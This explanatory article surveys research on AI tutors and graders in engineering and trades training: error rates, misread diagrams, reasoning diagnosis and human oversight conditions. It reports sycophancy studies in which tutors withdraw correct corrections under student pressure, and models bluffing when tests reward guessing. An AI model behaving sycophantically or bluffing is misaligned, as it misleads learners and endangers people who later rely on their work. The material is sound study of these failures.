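# Human oversight of AI tutoring and assessment tools in technical training

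## What are AI tutoring and assessment tools, and what does overseeing them involve?

AI tutoring and assessment tools explain a subject to learners, respond to their attempts at a task, or propose marks for their work. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, correct or stop what the tool does, and is responsible for the result. Oversight matters most in technical training because mistakes in the skills it teaches have practical consequences.

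In a statics course, engineering students calculate the forces in structures at rest, such as a roof truss. A sign error can make a bar in compression appear to be in tension, and a slender bar that would hold well in tension may buckle under compression. In a maintenance course for aircraft or electrical equipment, trainees read wiring diagrams, work out currents and trace faults. In surgical simulation, students practise manual skills. The trial report *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* describes a typical task on a simulator that reproduces the look, sound and feel of brain tissue. The student removes a tumour with an aspirator in one hand and forceps in the other, trying to cause as little bleeding and damage as possible.

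### Types of tool

These courses produce different kinds of evidence about a learner, from a page of working to a record of hand movements, so the tools differ too.

| Tool | Takes in | Puts out | Basis for its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent tutoring system | Each step of a solution, and the learner's past work | A hint or correction on that step; the next task | An explicit model of the subject |
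| LLM tutor | Questions and answers in ordinary language, often with images | Explanations, questions and hints | Patterns in the text on which the large language model (LLM) trained |
| Simulator tutor | Force, speed and position of instruments | A skill score, coaching, warnings | Recorded performances of experts and novices |
| Automated scoring engine | Finished answers to one type of task | A predicted mark | Earlier answers with human marks |
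| AI grader | Finished work and a prompt, usually with a mark scheme | A proposed mark or written feedback | An LLM's response to the prompt |

An intelligent tutoring system holds knowledge of the content, the student and teaching strategy, according to the survey *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2018). An outer loop selects the next task from the learner's history, while an inner loop follows the steps within a task and responds to each. The programming tutor in *SCRIPT* (2026), built for a German university, works this way. Its inner loop predicts a useful next step and gives a hint that doesn't reveal all of it. An explicit model of the subject also lets a tutor diagnose a student's work in detail. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats distinguishing between optimal steps, valid but roundabout steps and wrong steps as central to such systems. The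 drawback is the work people must do to write the model.

An LLM tutor avoids most of that labour. *Chrysalis* (2025) names Khanmigo and OpenAI's study mode as commercial examples. A trainee can ask either one almost anything in their own words and get an answer that nobody has written or checked in advance.

Some designs combine the two. *CircuTutor* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for direct-current circuits in which a standard circuit solver computes voltage, current and power. The tutor then uses rules to compare the learner's answer with the computed result and find a likely misconception, and an LLM writes the explanation from that evidence. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) applies the same principle to programming. Its tutor compiles, runs and tests the code to determine whether it is correct, and the LLM only describes the results.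 This makes a large difference to oversight because an instructor can verify a solver or a set of tests once and rely on it afterwards, which is not possible with an LLM's free text.

Simulator tutors can work without language. The surgical system in *Continuous monitoring of surgical bimanual expertise using deep neural networks* (Yilmaz, Winkler-Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) takes in sixteen measures every 0.2 seconds, including the force on each instrument, the distance between the instrument tips, bleeding and damage to healthy tissue. A neural network trained on performances by neurosurgeons and medical students converts these measures into a score between −1 (novice) and 1 (expert), and other networks produce coaching and risk warnings. *The Virtual Operative Assistant* describes a tool that shows the trainee a classification after the task, with the measures in small groups to avoid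 presenting too many figures at once. Such tools cannot invent a fact in a sentence, but they can miss whatever the simulator does not record, such as a trainee's reason for pausing.

Marking tools also vary, though they share the label "AI marking". *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for England's qualifications regulator Ofqual, covers vocational and technical qualifications as well as school examinations. In the oldest type of scoring engine, designers choose the features that count, and experts can trace how a mark was produced. They can't do this with a neural network that learns from human marks, though it still gives the same answer the same mark every time. An LLM, whether fine-tuned on marked answers or only prompted, lacks that traceability too and may also mark the same answer differently each time. A prompted LLM is attractive because one system can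 serve many tasks without a stock of marked scripts for each, which a maintenance course with twenty trainees a year will never have.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

An LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing how probable every possible next token is given the text so far. Training fits these probabilities to the language of a vast body of text, so the output reads well. The procedure does not check whether the resulting statement is true. A hallucination is a fluent, plausible output that is false or unsupported. The term is still widely used, although Williamson considers it unhelpful because a model perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive.

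*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. During the initial training on text, a model can learn anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling, but arbitrary facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the analysis predicts that the model, before any further training, will give false dates for at least a fifth of birthday questions. The tightening torque for a fitting listed in only one manual is arguably a fact of this kind, whereas Ohm's law appears in many texts.

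Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They award one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point more on average. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in an exam. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) identifies training on human ratings as another source of inaccuracy. Such training favours answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement. This leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which is a problem in a tutor because learners are often mistaken.

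The same prompt can also give different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an example in which four possible continuations have probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. A program that always picks the most likely one will repeat the same answer. Most systems instead choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in this example they would pick a less likely continuation more than a third of the time. A setting called temperature adjusts the probability of the most likely continuation, which is 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 45 percent at 2. Each chosen token becomes part of the text used to choose the next one, so "series" in place of "parallel" early on can change the rest of an explanation.

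Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation, because how a provider's servers batch and compute requests can shift the probabilities slightly, and providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. An instructor who has tried a prompt once has therefore seen only one of the possible responses. As Williamson explains, the probabilities are also an unreliable indicator of truth, because they measure how likely a word is to come next, and a false sentence can consist of very likely words.

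### Formative and summative use

Formative assessment guides learning, and summative assessment decides a grade, pass or certificate. The same tool can do both, depending on how it is used. Yilmaz and colleagues, for instance, intend their simulator score either for feedback during an operation or for a summative judgement at the end.

A wrong hint mainly harms the trainee, who loses time or picks up a misconception that the next exercise, a classmate or an instructor may correct. If the trainee is already working on live equipment, though, the harm can be immediate. A wrong fail also harms the trainee, who has good reason to appeal. A wrong pass harms other people, such as passengers, patients or colleagues who later work on the same equipment. It is also harder to undo, because the holder may have been working on the strength of the certificate for months. Hardly anyone appeals against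 a pass, so the error can stay hidden until something breaks.

The quality of summative marks depends on their reliability, which is their consistency, and their validity, which is whether they measure the competence they are meant to measure. A grader that always rewards neat layout but never checks the current is perfectly reliable but nearly worthless for certifying electricians. Williamson therefore holds that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, and that more evidence is needed when the stakes are higher or the tool has more influence on the outcome.

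### One wrong answer and three chances to catch it

A person can act on a tool's output by approving content before use, intervening during use, or reviewing afterwards. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, considers intervention during use potentially the most consequential of these, because the output has not yet taken effect. With marking, a person can intervene in this way until the mark is released.

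In an invented example from an electrical maintenance course, a 24-volt supply feeds two lamps in parallel, each with a resistance of 12 ohms. The trainee has to find the current in each lamp and then choose a supply cable. Each lamp gets the full 24 volts and draws 2 amperes, so the cable carries 4 amperes. The trainee adds the resistances as if the lamps were in series, gets 24 ohms, and answers 1 ampere for each lamp and 1 for the cable. A cable chosen for 1 ampere would carry four times the expected current and, because heating grows with the square of the current, give off sixteen times the expected heat.

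Before the course begins, the instructor can give the LLM tutor the problem, enter the correct answer and common trainee mistakes, and repeat each entry several times. The diagram needs a separate check. The system of Luo and colleagues confirms that a circuit is complete and solvable before a learner sees it, but a parallel circuit misread as a series one can also be solvable. The solver would then confirm the trainee's incorrect answer of 1 ampere. This error can be ruled out only by comparing the system's version of the circuit with the original drawing.

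Suppose the trial runs go well and the problem goes live. The LLM tutor then accepts the trainee's answer and praises the working. An instructor in the workshop can still step in before the trainee picks up a cable, provided something draws attention to the exchange, such as an alert when the tutor's reply and a solver's result disagree. The instructor can also ask how the trainee arrived at the figure. A trainee who treats the supply as a source of constant current, one of the common misconceptions that Luo and colleagues list, would reason that the 2 amperes for one lamp now split between two. That trainee would also answer 1 ampere per lamp, but would need a different explanation. The instructor can do neither if the trainee is working at home at ten in the evening.

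The remaining chance to catch the error is in the record. Reading a sample of conversations the next morning, the instructor can find the exchange, correct the trainee, look for others who received the same reply, and withdraw the problem or connect it to a solver. This is soon enough if the exercise was practice. If an AI grader had awarded a pass for the same working in a final test, and the result had gone out, the remedy would be to reopen the result and perhaps to inspect the trainee's work since. The sample must also include passes, because a course that reviews only fails and appeals would miss a trainee who was wrongly passed. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends sampling at a defined rate, with 10 percent of decision logs as an example, and including both positive and negative outcomes.

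### What makes oversight real

Naming an instructor on the form does not ensure that they will take any of these chances. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: the person must have the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and the intention to reduce risk. The paper tests this account against the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act. To meet these conditions in a course, an instructor needs knowledge, information, time and authority.

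Knowledge means the reviewer could have solved the circuit unaided and knows how the tool fails. Information means access to the diagram, the trainee's working and the tool's full reply. A reviewer who sees only "8 out of 10, good understanding of Ohm's law" cannot check whether that assessment is right.

A reviewer with sixty scripts to check in an hour has one minute for each, which may not be enough to find the line where the resistance calculation went wrong. Time pressure makes reviewers more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias also grows with a tool's good record, since people reasonably pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. Anchoring, the influence of a first number on later judgement, also draws reviewers towards the tool's proposed mark when they see it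 before reading the work.

Authority is the condition that institutions most easily grant on paper alone. EDPS recalls that when Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, an external advisory group had no power to change how it was applied. EDPS also describes Polish employment advisers who could formally override a system that categorised job seekers, but had heavy workloads and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference. A milder version is a rule that reviewers must write a report whenever they override the tool, but not when they agree with it. An instructor whose appraisal depends on the pass rate has a further reason to let the 1-ampere answer through.

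Even a reviewer with all of this cannot make up for a poor tool. Under the EDPS checklist, a frequent need for intervention is a sign that the system is deficient and should not be used until its risks are under control. If the instructor has to correct every fourth reply about parallel circuits, the course needs to connect the tutor to a solver before adding a second instructor.

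## How often do AI tutors get technical content wrong?

AI tutors make almost no mistakes on some technical tasks and lose about half the marks on others. They do well on short programming exercises and much worse on photographs of real wiring, problems spread over several diagrams, and jobs that depend on local regulations. Most of the evidence comes from tests of the LLM alone on set questions, which indicate what a learner would receive if nothing checked the answers first. Results differ under human supervision, and a supervised trial on the school mathematics platform Eedi had a low error rate.

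### One question asked a hundred times

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested GPT-5.1, a model behind ChatGPT, on 20 questions from a standard multiple-choice test of basic mechanics and 26 from a similar test of electricity and magnetism. They sent the model a screenshot of each question 100 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and allowed it to reply only with a single letter from A to E. GPT-5.1 was right in 76.25 percent of the mechanics trials and 57.12 percent of the electricity and magnetism trials. Its accuracy varied by question, from always right to never right.

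| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 26 |
| Right in all 100 trials | 11 | 11 |
| Right in some trials | 6 | 13 |
| Right in no trial | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers in total | 1,525 of 2,000 | 1,485 of 2,600 |

Some errors varied between trials. On several questions, the answers were split between two or three options, so a second attempt would often contradict the first. On two mechanics questions, however, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials.

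Asking the same question again exposes an unstable error because the answers vary. If a model splits evenly between two letters, five attempts will all give the same letter only about once in 16 times. A repeated error produces the same wrong answer every time, which a trainee may take as confirmation. One electricity question fell between these two cases. GPT-5.1 never chose the right letter and gave one wrong letter 87 times, so a trainee who asked three times would see that letter every time in about two cases out of three.

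If an AI tutor makes the same error every time, an instructor who knows the right answer can find it with one trial run. Without that run, every trainee gets the same wrong answer, and comparing notes won't reveal it. Rare errors are harder to find in advance. GPT-5.1 got three of the mechanics questions right 98 times out of 100 each. An instructor who ran one of those questions ten times would have about a four in five chance of seeing no error, yet in a class of 60 about one trainee would get a wrong answer.

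The percentages don't transfer directly to a tutor in use. GPT-5.1 had to answer with a single letter, so it had no room to set out its working, and we can't tell whether it misunderstood the physics or misread the picture. Both tests examine concepts more than calculation, and newer models have since appeared. The gap between the two subjects may not hold more generally. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) 24x7 Tutor* (Nikolic, Vu and colleagues, 2026), three research assistants simulated tutoring sessions on 35 topics with older tools. ChatGPT-4 did well in electrical engineering and mathematics but less well in mechanical engineering, and minor inaccuracies were frequent. A survey tested whether engineering students would notice two of GPT-5.1's commonly repeated errors.

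### Results for newer models

Introductory programming is the clearest success. In *Low Effort, High Grades?*, Chen, Eggl and colleagues gave six LLMs 24 real assignments from three university courses in programming, numerical methods and algorithms. The models scored between 93 and 98 percent overall, and all six got full marks on the introductory coding tasks, although there were only four. They did slightly worse on short questions about numerical concepts, where the lowest score was 87 percent. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes missed equations or numbers in a screenshot. The more recent models had less trouble with this.

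LLMs have also become better at solving circuit problems. In *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o could reliably solve only 48 percent of 102 types of undergraduate circuit problem. In their own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66 of 83 textbook problems (79.52 percent) without any help. The two tests used different problems, so the figures give only a rough idea of the improvement.

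By October 2026, models could also identify mechanical parts under favourable conditions. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose from a fixed list of candidates and named every part in the main test correctly, from a simple bolt to a complex bearing. A trainee with an unlabelled part in a workshop does not have such a list.

AI models still make many errors on harder engineering questions. *MechReason* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,263 questions built from mechanical engineering papers, such as why a process fails or how a design will perform. The full collection averages nearly three images per question. The researchers removed figures that would give the answer away, so models had to work it out from the earlier evidence. The best model scored 62.89 percent. Most errors involved faulty reasoning, poor use of the images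 or missing essential information, and few involved made-up content. However, the models had no calculation or search tools, and another LLM judged whether their answers matched the reference answers.

AI models still make mistakes on technical work when they have tools. *PLE* (2026) contains 85 physical-engineering tasks, which models attempted inside agent software such as Claude Code and Codex. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean score, 50.6 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 48.3 percent. The scores are averages over a rubric, so 50 percent does not mean that half of the tasks were right. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged whether answers met the rubric items, which may have favoured its own work. Scores improved quickly between generations, from about 14 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to up to 43 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

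These tests differ from first-year worksheets, and their results limit what an instructor can infer from a model's success with textbook problems. A tutor that solves every exercise in a statics course may still fail when a trainee brings in three drawings and a test report from work.

### Kinds of error

Misreading a diagram can make a solution wrong before any calculation begins. Of the 17 problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in the test by Chen, Sun and colleagues, 13 involved the polarity of a source, the direction of a current or the connections between components. The model sometimes reversed a source's plus and minus signs when it saw the whole circuit but read them correctly in a cropped picture of the source alone, so the amount of detail in the full diagram seems to have been the problem. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) gives examples of models misreading handwriting, such as dropping the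 minus sign from a voltage and reading 20000 as "2a000".

Photographs of real circuits are even harder for AI tutors to interpret, because wires cross and the camera angle hides where they end. In *Chat Debugging*, Hu and Ash (2026) studied 17 chat logs from a laboratory exam in which students had 30 minutes to find a fault in a circuit. ChatGPT and Gemini often included the true cause among their first suggestions. Almost all of their factual errors came after a student uploaded an image. In one case, a black clip was correctly on the ground rail but appeared from above to touch the positive rail, and ChatGPT told the student to move it.

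In another case, the circuit board had no fault, but the student had incorrectly set up the oscilloscope, the instrument that displays the signal. After looking at a photograph, ChatGPT said it was "99% confident" that the wires were on the wrong pins of a chip, when they were on the right ones. It asked for a second photograph, treated it as proof, and made three more false statements about the wiring. Seventeen logs from volunteers can't be used to estimate an error rate, but this one shows why another photograph is not an independent check.

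A false assumption can also make an answer wrong even when every later step is sound. Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, describe a 6-metre beam with one support 2 metres from the left end and another at the right end. A load of 40 kilonewtons rests on the overhanging left part. The beam would tip like a seesaw, so the right-hand support must hold it down with a force of 10 kilonewtons while the left-hand support pushes up with 50. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both models from 2024, assumed that both supports push upwards. One gave forces of 10 and 30 kilonewtons, and the other gave the same values with the supports swapped.

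The forces in each wrong answer add up to 40, so both answers pass the first check many students learn, which is whether the vertical forces balance. Only checking the turning effects reveals the mistake. On a real structure, an engineer who relied on either answer would provide no fixing to stop the right-hand end from lifting.

Models also invent details that nothing in the problem supports. In the tests by Hope and colleagues, they sometimes added forces that did not exist, more often when the prompt included an image. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) put GPT-4 through an aerospace control course in autumn 2024. GPT-4's project reports contained precise figures without justification, such as a settling time of 2.3 seconds. A trainee could easily mistake such a figure for a measurement and copy it into a procedure.

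There are few documented cases from the trades, and they are weak evidence of how often errors occur. In Electrical Contractor's *A.I. and electrical safety a potentially dangerous combination*, a columnist describes reviewing draft safety articles with alarming errors, including false statements about the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The people who sent the drafts said their source was the internet or, more recently, an AI app. The columnist could not always tell whether a person had copied obsolete material or an AI app had written it, but an apprentice would be reading the wrong rule in either case.

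Some answers could be correct elsewhere but are wrong where the trainee will use them. Chen, Eggl and colleagues found that the models they tested sometimes used methods the course had not taught. Puthumanaillam and colleagues reported that GPT-4 also used advanced control techniques in basic assignments. Rabb (2026), in *Before Detection*, gave 21 control questions to ChatGPT-5.2, Llama-3 and a GPT-4 version of Copilot, and found that some models were more prone to overcomplicated solutions than others. A trainee may lose a few marks for such answers in a mathematics course, but in a trade an answer must follow the local standard to be correct.

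*Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* examines AI advice on wiring a two-zone heat pump in a real house. The installation had to meet both the National Electrical Code, the US wiring standard, and the manufacturer's limits. The AI's recommendations were plausible but relied on incomplete assumptions, and they needed revision before the design was acceptable. Someone checking only the electrical calculation could miss this type of error, because the calculation may be right for a different unit or code.

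### What technical safeguards can fix

Calculation tools can prevent arithmetic errors. When GPT-4o multiplied masses and accelerations unaided in 100 trials, its results were off by an average of 13.73 percent. After Hope and colleagues told it to use Python, a programming language, every result was right. With the same instruction, it still got the supports wrong in the beam problem. Python evaluates whatever equation the model writes, including one based on a false assumption.

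A simulator can do more because it applies the laws of the subject. Chen, Sun and colleagues built a system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro first describes the circuit in text, using cropped pictures to check the circuit's sources. Gemini then solves the problem and separately writes an input file for ngspice, a circuit simulator. If Gemini's answer matches the simulator's, the system accepts the solution. Otherwise, it tries again and refers any persistent disagreement to a person.

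This raised the number of correct solutions from 66 to 81 out of 83. On hand-drawn versions of the diagrams, accuracy rose from 61–71 percent to around 90 percent. On problems from another textbook, it rose from 58 to 84 percent, so an instructor should not expect the best figure to hold for new material. The remaining errors came mainly from misread circuits. In one of the 83 problems, Gemini and ngspice gave the same wrong answer because both used the same faulty description. Seventeen of the 83 problems were not suited to ngspice.

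Repeated sampling, which needs no simulator, has the tutor answer the same question several times and keep the most common answer. This helps only if the right answer is already the most common. If a model chooses the right letter on a multiple-choice question 60 percent of the time and one wrong letter otherwise, the majority of five attempts will be right about 68 percent of the time. At 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 32 percent of the time, so voting makes accuracy worse. Voting also can't correct the errors that GPT-5.1 repeated in all 100 trials. A safer use is to treat disagreement among the answers as a warning and send the question to an instructor.

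Retrieval addresses missing or outdated facts. The tutor searches a set of approved documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so it can take a tightening torque from the current manual instead of guessing. Aircraft maintenance is an obvious use because technicians must consult manuals, parts catalogues, service bulletins and safety directives, and finding the right page takes time. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) applies the method to the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft.

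The search can still return the wrong page, or the right page for another version of the aircraft. The manual may also be incomplete. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026) identifies gaps in the information about tools in maintenance manuals, and warns that using the wrong tool can damage the hardware. Its system therefore adds a separate step to suggest tools. Even with the right text, a model may still apply it poorly. In the control course, adding lecture notes to the prompt raised GPT-4's scores by only one or two percentage points in most categories.

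A verified solution is the most direct protection against a repeated error, because an instructor has already established the answer to that exact problem. It also helps when the model could not have solved the problem itself. Chen, Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4o assessed circuit homework more reliably when it had a detailed problem description and a reference solution. Preparing these for every exercise is a lot of work, and the benefit may not extend to similar problems. Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave GPT-4 solved midterm questions before a final exam that repeated many of them with small changes, and its results barely improved.

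Verified solutions don't cover the questions that trainees think of themselves. For example, a verified solution for two lamps on a 24-volt supply gives the current in each lamp, but not what happens if the trainee adds a third lamp with a different resistance. A tutor connected to a solver can calculate the new currents. But whether the existing cable is still acceptable depends on its length, its surroundings and the local wiring rules, and the trainee may not have mentioned any of these.

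## How well do AI tutors judge a learner's reasoning?

AI tutors almost always recognise a correct, standard solution. They are much less reliable when a learner takes an unusual but valid route, makes a mistake, or reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from logic, mathematics and introductory science, where researchers can establish which steps are valid. The findings probably apply better to circuit analysis and statics, where each line of working must also follow from earlier ones, than to manual skills.

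### Why solving and diagnosing differ

An AI tutor needs only one method to solve a problem, but to judge a trainee's attempt it must follow whichever method the trainee used. Suppose the problem is to find the total current drawn by two lamps on a 24-volt supply, which is 4 amperes. One trainee may add the currents in the two lamps, while another combines the resistances into 6 ohms and divides 24 by 6. If the answer is wrong, the tutor also has to find where the reasoning first failed and what belief led to the mistake.

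Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to solve mathematics problems and to find the earliest wrong step in written solutions to the same problems. Both models judged solutions better when they could solve the problem themselves, but solving it did not guarantee a correct judgment. GPT-4 correctly solved a problem about counting days in a month, then criticised a late counting slip in a faulty solution and missed the earlier step where the reasoning had gone wrong. A learner who followed that advice would have corrected the slip and kept the underlying mistake. However, the scoring was strict. In another case, GPT-4 was marked wrong because it gave the wrong step number, even though it described the right mistake.

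Training may contribute to tutors' poor judgement. *DICE* (2026) attributes the problem to example replies written for training by people and models that usually have the correct solution in front of them. A tutor in use may have to judge an answer without it. In the paper's simulated sessions, one tutor told a student "That's correct!" about a wrong answer, and another asked three more guiding questions before confirming a right one.

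### Optimal, roundabout and wrong steps

Yasir and colleagues tested how well AI tutors judge individual steps in propositional logic, where students derive a conclusion from given statements using fixed rules. They took 516 unfinished proofs from the logs of a university tutoring system and mapped every step that the 15 rules allowed. They could then classify each step as optimal, valid but suboptimal (it obeys the rules but doesn't bring the proof closer to the conclusion), or incorrect.

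Seven LLMs played both student and tutor. As a student, each model wrote a next step for every proof and explained its reasoning. As a tutor, it labelled a step and wrote feedback under three conditions. The "peer" saw only the recommended next step, and the "teacher" also saw the rule and statements that justified it. The "judge" saw everything the teacher saw, plus the peer's feedback. With 516 proofs, seven models and three conditions, there were 10,836 pairs of solution and feedback.

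The table reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses steps of a given type or labels other steps as that type. Ranges cover the three conditions.

| Model | F1, optimal | F1, valid but suboptimal | F1, incorrect | Suboptimal steps called incorrect | Incorrect steps called valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.49–0.57 | 0.40–0.42 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 0.99 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.38–0.40 | 41% | 30% |
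| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.04–0.09 | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.99 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.09–0.19 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.99 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.07–0.12 | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 0.95 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.09–0.15 | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.00–0.17 | 0.45–0.55 | 91% | 6% |

All seven models did well on optimal steps, but several were heavily biased toward accepting or rejecting the rest. Llama 3.3 accepted few incorrect steps, but only because it rejected nearly everything that was not optimal. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted most incorrect steps. If a tutor labeled steps at random, the share of incorrect steps it accepted and the share of valid but suboptimal steps it rejected would add up to 100 percent, however strict or lenient it was. The total was 98 percent for Llama 3.3 and 67 percent for GPT-4.1, the lowest of the seven, so even the best model was far from dependable.

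A trainee might trace a dead circuit from the lamp back to the supply when the course teaches the opposite direction. A tutor with Llama's bias would probably tell the trainee to start again, even though the method works. One with Gemini's bias would accept the method, but would probably also accept a test on the wrong terminals.

More information made little difference to classification scores. The choice of model explained over 95 percent of the variation, and the feedback condition less than 1 percent. A second look by the same model did not reliably help either. In one proof, the given statement was "it is not the case that G is false and B is true". The simulated student cancelled the two negatives and concluded that G and B are both true. If G means "the valve is open" and B means "the pump is running", the statement rules out only the pump running with the valve shut, but the student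 concluded that the valve is open and the pump is running. The peer praised the step. The judge had the correct step available but still called the student's step "a good attempt" and advised using another rule first.

Two human raters also scored 100 pairs of solution and feedback in each condition. The feedback scored lowest on identifying the error and suggesting a useful next step for the student. Models sometimes labelled a step correctly but still wrote vague praise instead of useful help.

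The number of pairs implies that each model judged only the steps it had written. A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may well miss the same mistake when tutoring, and the seven models did not face the same mistakes. The models are also well behind those available in October 2026. The table is therefore better evidence of which kinds of error to look for than of how often a current tutor makes them.

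A trial in a law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia found similar errors with real students. Between 40 and 54 percent of the chatbot's conversations about problem scenarios contained inaccurate or misleading feedback. For simple short-answer questions, the share was between 6 and 27 percent, although the chatbot still sometimes affirmed a wrong answer before giving the right one.

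### Right answers that hide faulty reasoning

A wrong method gives the right answer when two errors cancel. In an invented example, a hydraulics trainee has to find the force from a piston with an area of 400 square millimetres under a pressure of 5 newtons per square millimetre, which is 2,000 newtons. The worksheet asks for the working in centimetres, and the trainee believes that a square centimetre contains 10 square millimetres instead of 100. The trainee therefore converts the area to 40 square centimetres instead of 4, and the pressure to 50 newtons per square centimetre instead of 500, and still gets 2,000 newtons.

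| | Correct conversion | Trainee's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 4 cm² | 40 cm² |
| Pressure | 500 N/cm² | 50 N/cm² |
| Force | 2,000 N | 2,000 N |

The trainee's area is ten times too large and the pressure ten times too small, so the force comes out right, and a tutor that compared only final answers would approve the work. On the next job, the gauge reads 500 newtons per square centimetre, and the trainee converts only the area. The trainee again makes it ten times too large, using 40 square centimetres instead of 4, and calculates a force of 20,000 newtons when the cylinder delivers 2,000.

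Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied right answers that hide misconceptions, using 20,964 student responses from the school mathematics platform Eedi. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front "since there are negatives". This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. Only 343 responses, or 1.6 percent, combined a right answer with a misconception. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71 percent of them, because the numbers in those questions happened to make common mistakes give the right answer.

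A small model trained on Eedi's labelled responses detected 57 percent of the hidden misconceptions in a test set of 61. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and further analysis suggested that it treated a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, a more capable LLM, detected 84 percent.

False alarms make such a detector hard to use. In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela tested Gemma 4, an LLM small enough to run on consumer hardware. It also found 84 percent of the 61 cases, but it wrongly reported a misconception in 18 percent of right answers with sound reasoning. In 1,000 submissions with the same mix, Gemma 4 would find about 13 of 16 hidden misconceptions and raise about 108 false alarms. Giving the model a mark scheme with the expected method reduced the false alarm rate from 25 to 18 percent but did not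 improve detection.

False alarms are a bigger problem for an instructor, who would soon lose patience with a hundred unnecessary alerts, than for an AI tutor, which can respond to each with another question. Imran and Bulathwela propose that the tutor ask about a missing step or set a similar problem in which the suspected mistake gives a wrong answer, and involve a teacher only if the doubt remains. In the hydraulics example, the tutor could set the same calculation with pressure already in newtons per square centimetre. The researchers generated follow-up questions for seven cases, but no students have answered them.

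Course designers can avoid much of the problem by checking whether known mistakes happen to give the right answer, and changing the question's numbers if they do. The 1.6 percent figure depends too heavily on two questions to be carried over to technical training. Eedi's students also wrote only 16 words on average, and an engineering trainee's full working gives a tutor more to judge.

### Giving way under pressure

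An AI tutor can diagnose a mistake correctly and then withdraw the correction when the learner objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a test for this form of sycophancy. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor's next reply is scored. The researchers wrote 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including physics and computer science, and combined each with three kinds of pressure and three levels of student confidence.

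GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same overall rate of sycophancy, 14.2 and 14.0 percent, but different kinds of pressure affected them most.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon that does not fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes, a textbook or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

A trainee's confidence had little effect on how GPT-5.2 responded to appeals to authority or feelings. It was about as likely to confirm a wrong belief when the trainee was hesitant as when the trainee was insistent.

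A tutor can concede a point without being sycophantic. It may reasonably follow an instructor's notation, and a trainee's notes may contain a local wiring rule that the model lacks. Harsh correction can also discourage learners. Kasneci and Kasneci accept these points and count a reply as sycophantic only if it endorses or substantially obscures a misconception that the tutor should correct at the learner's level. If a trainee says "my notes give 1 ampere for each lamp", a good tutor can ask to see the notes and still explain why each lamp draws 2 amperes.

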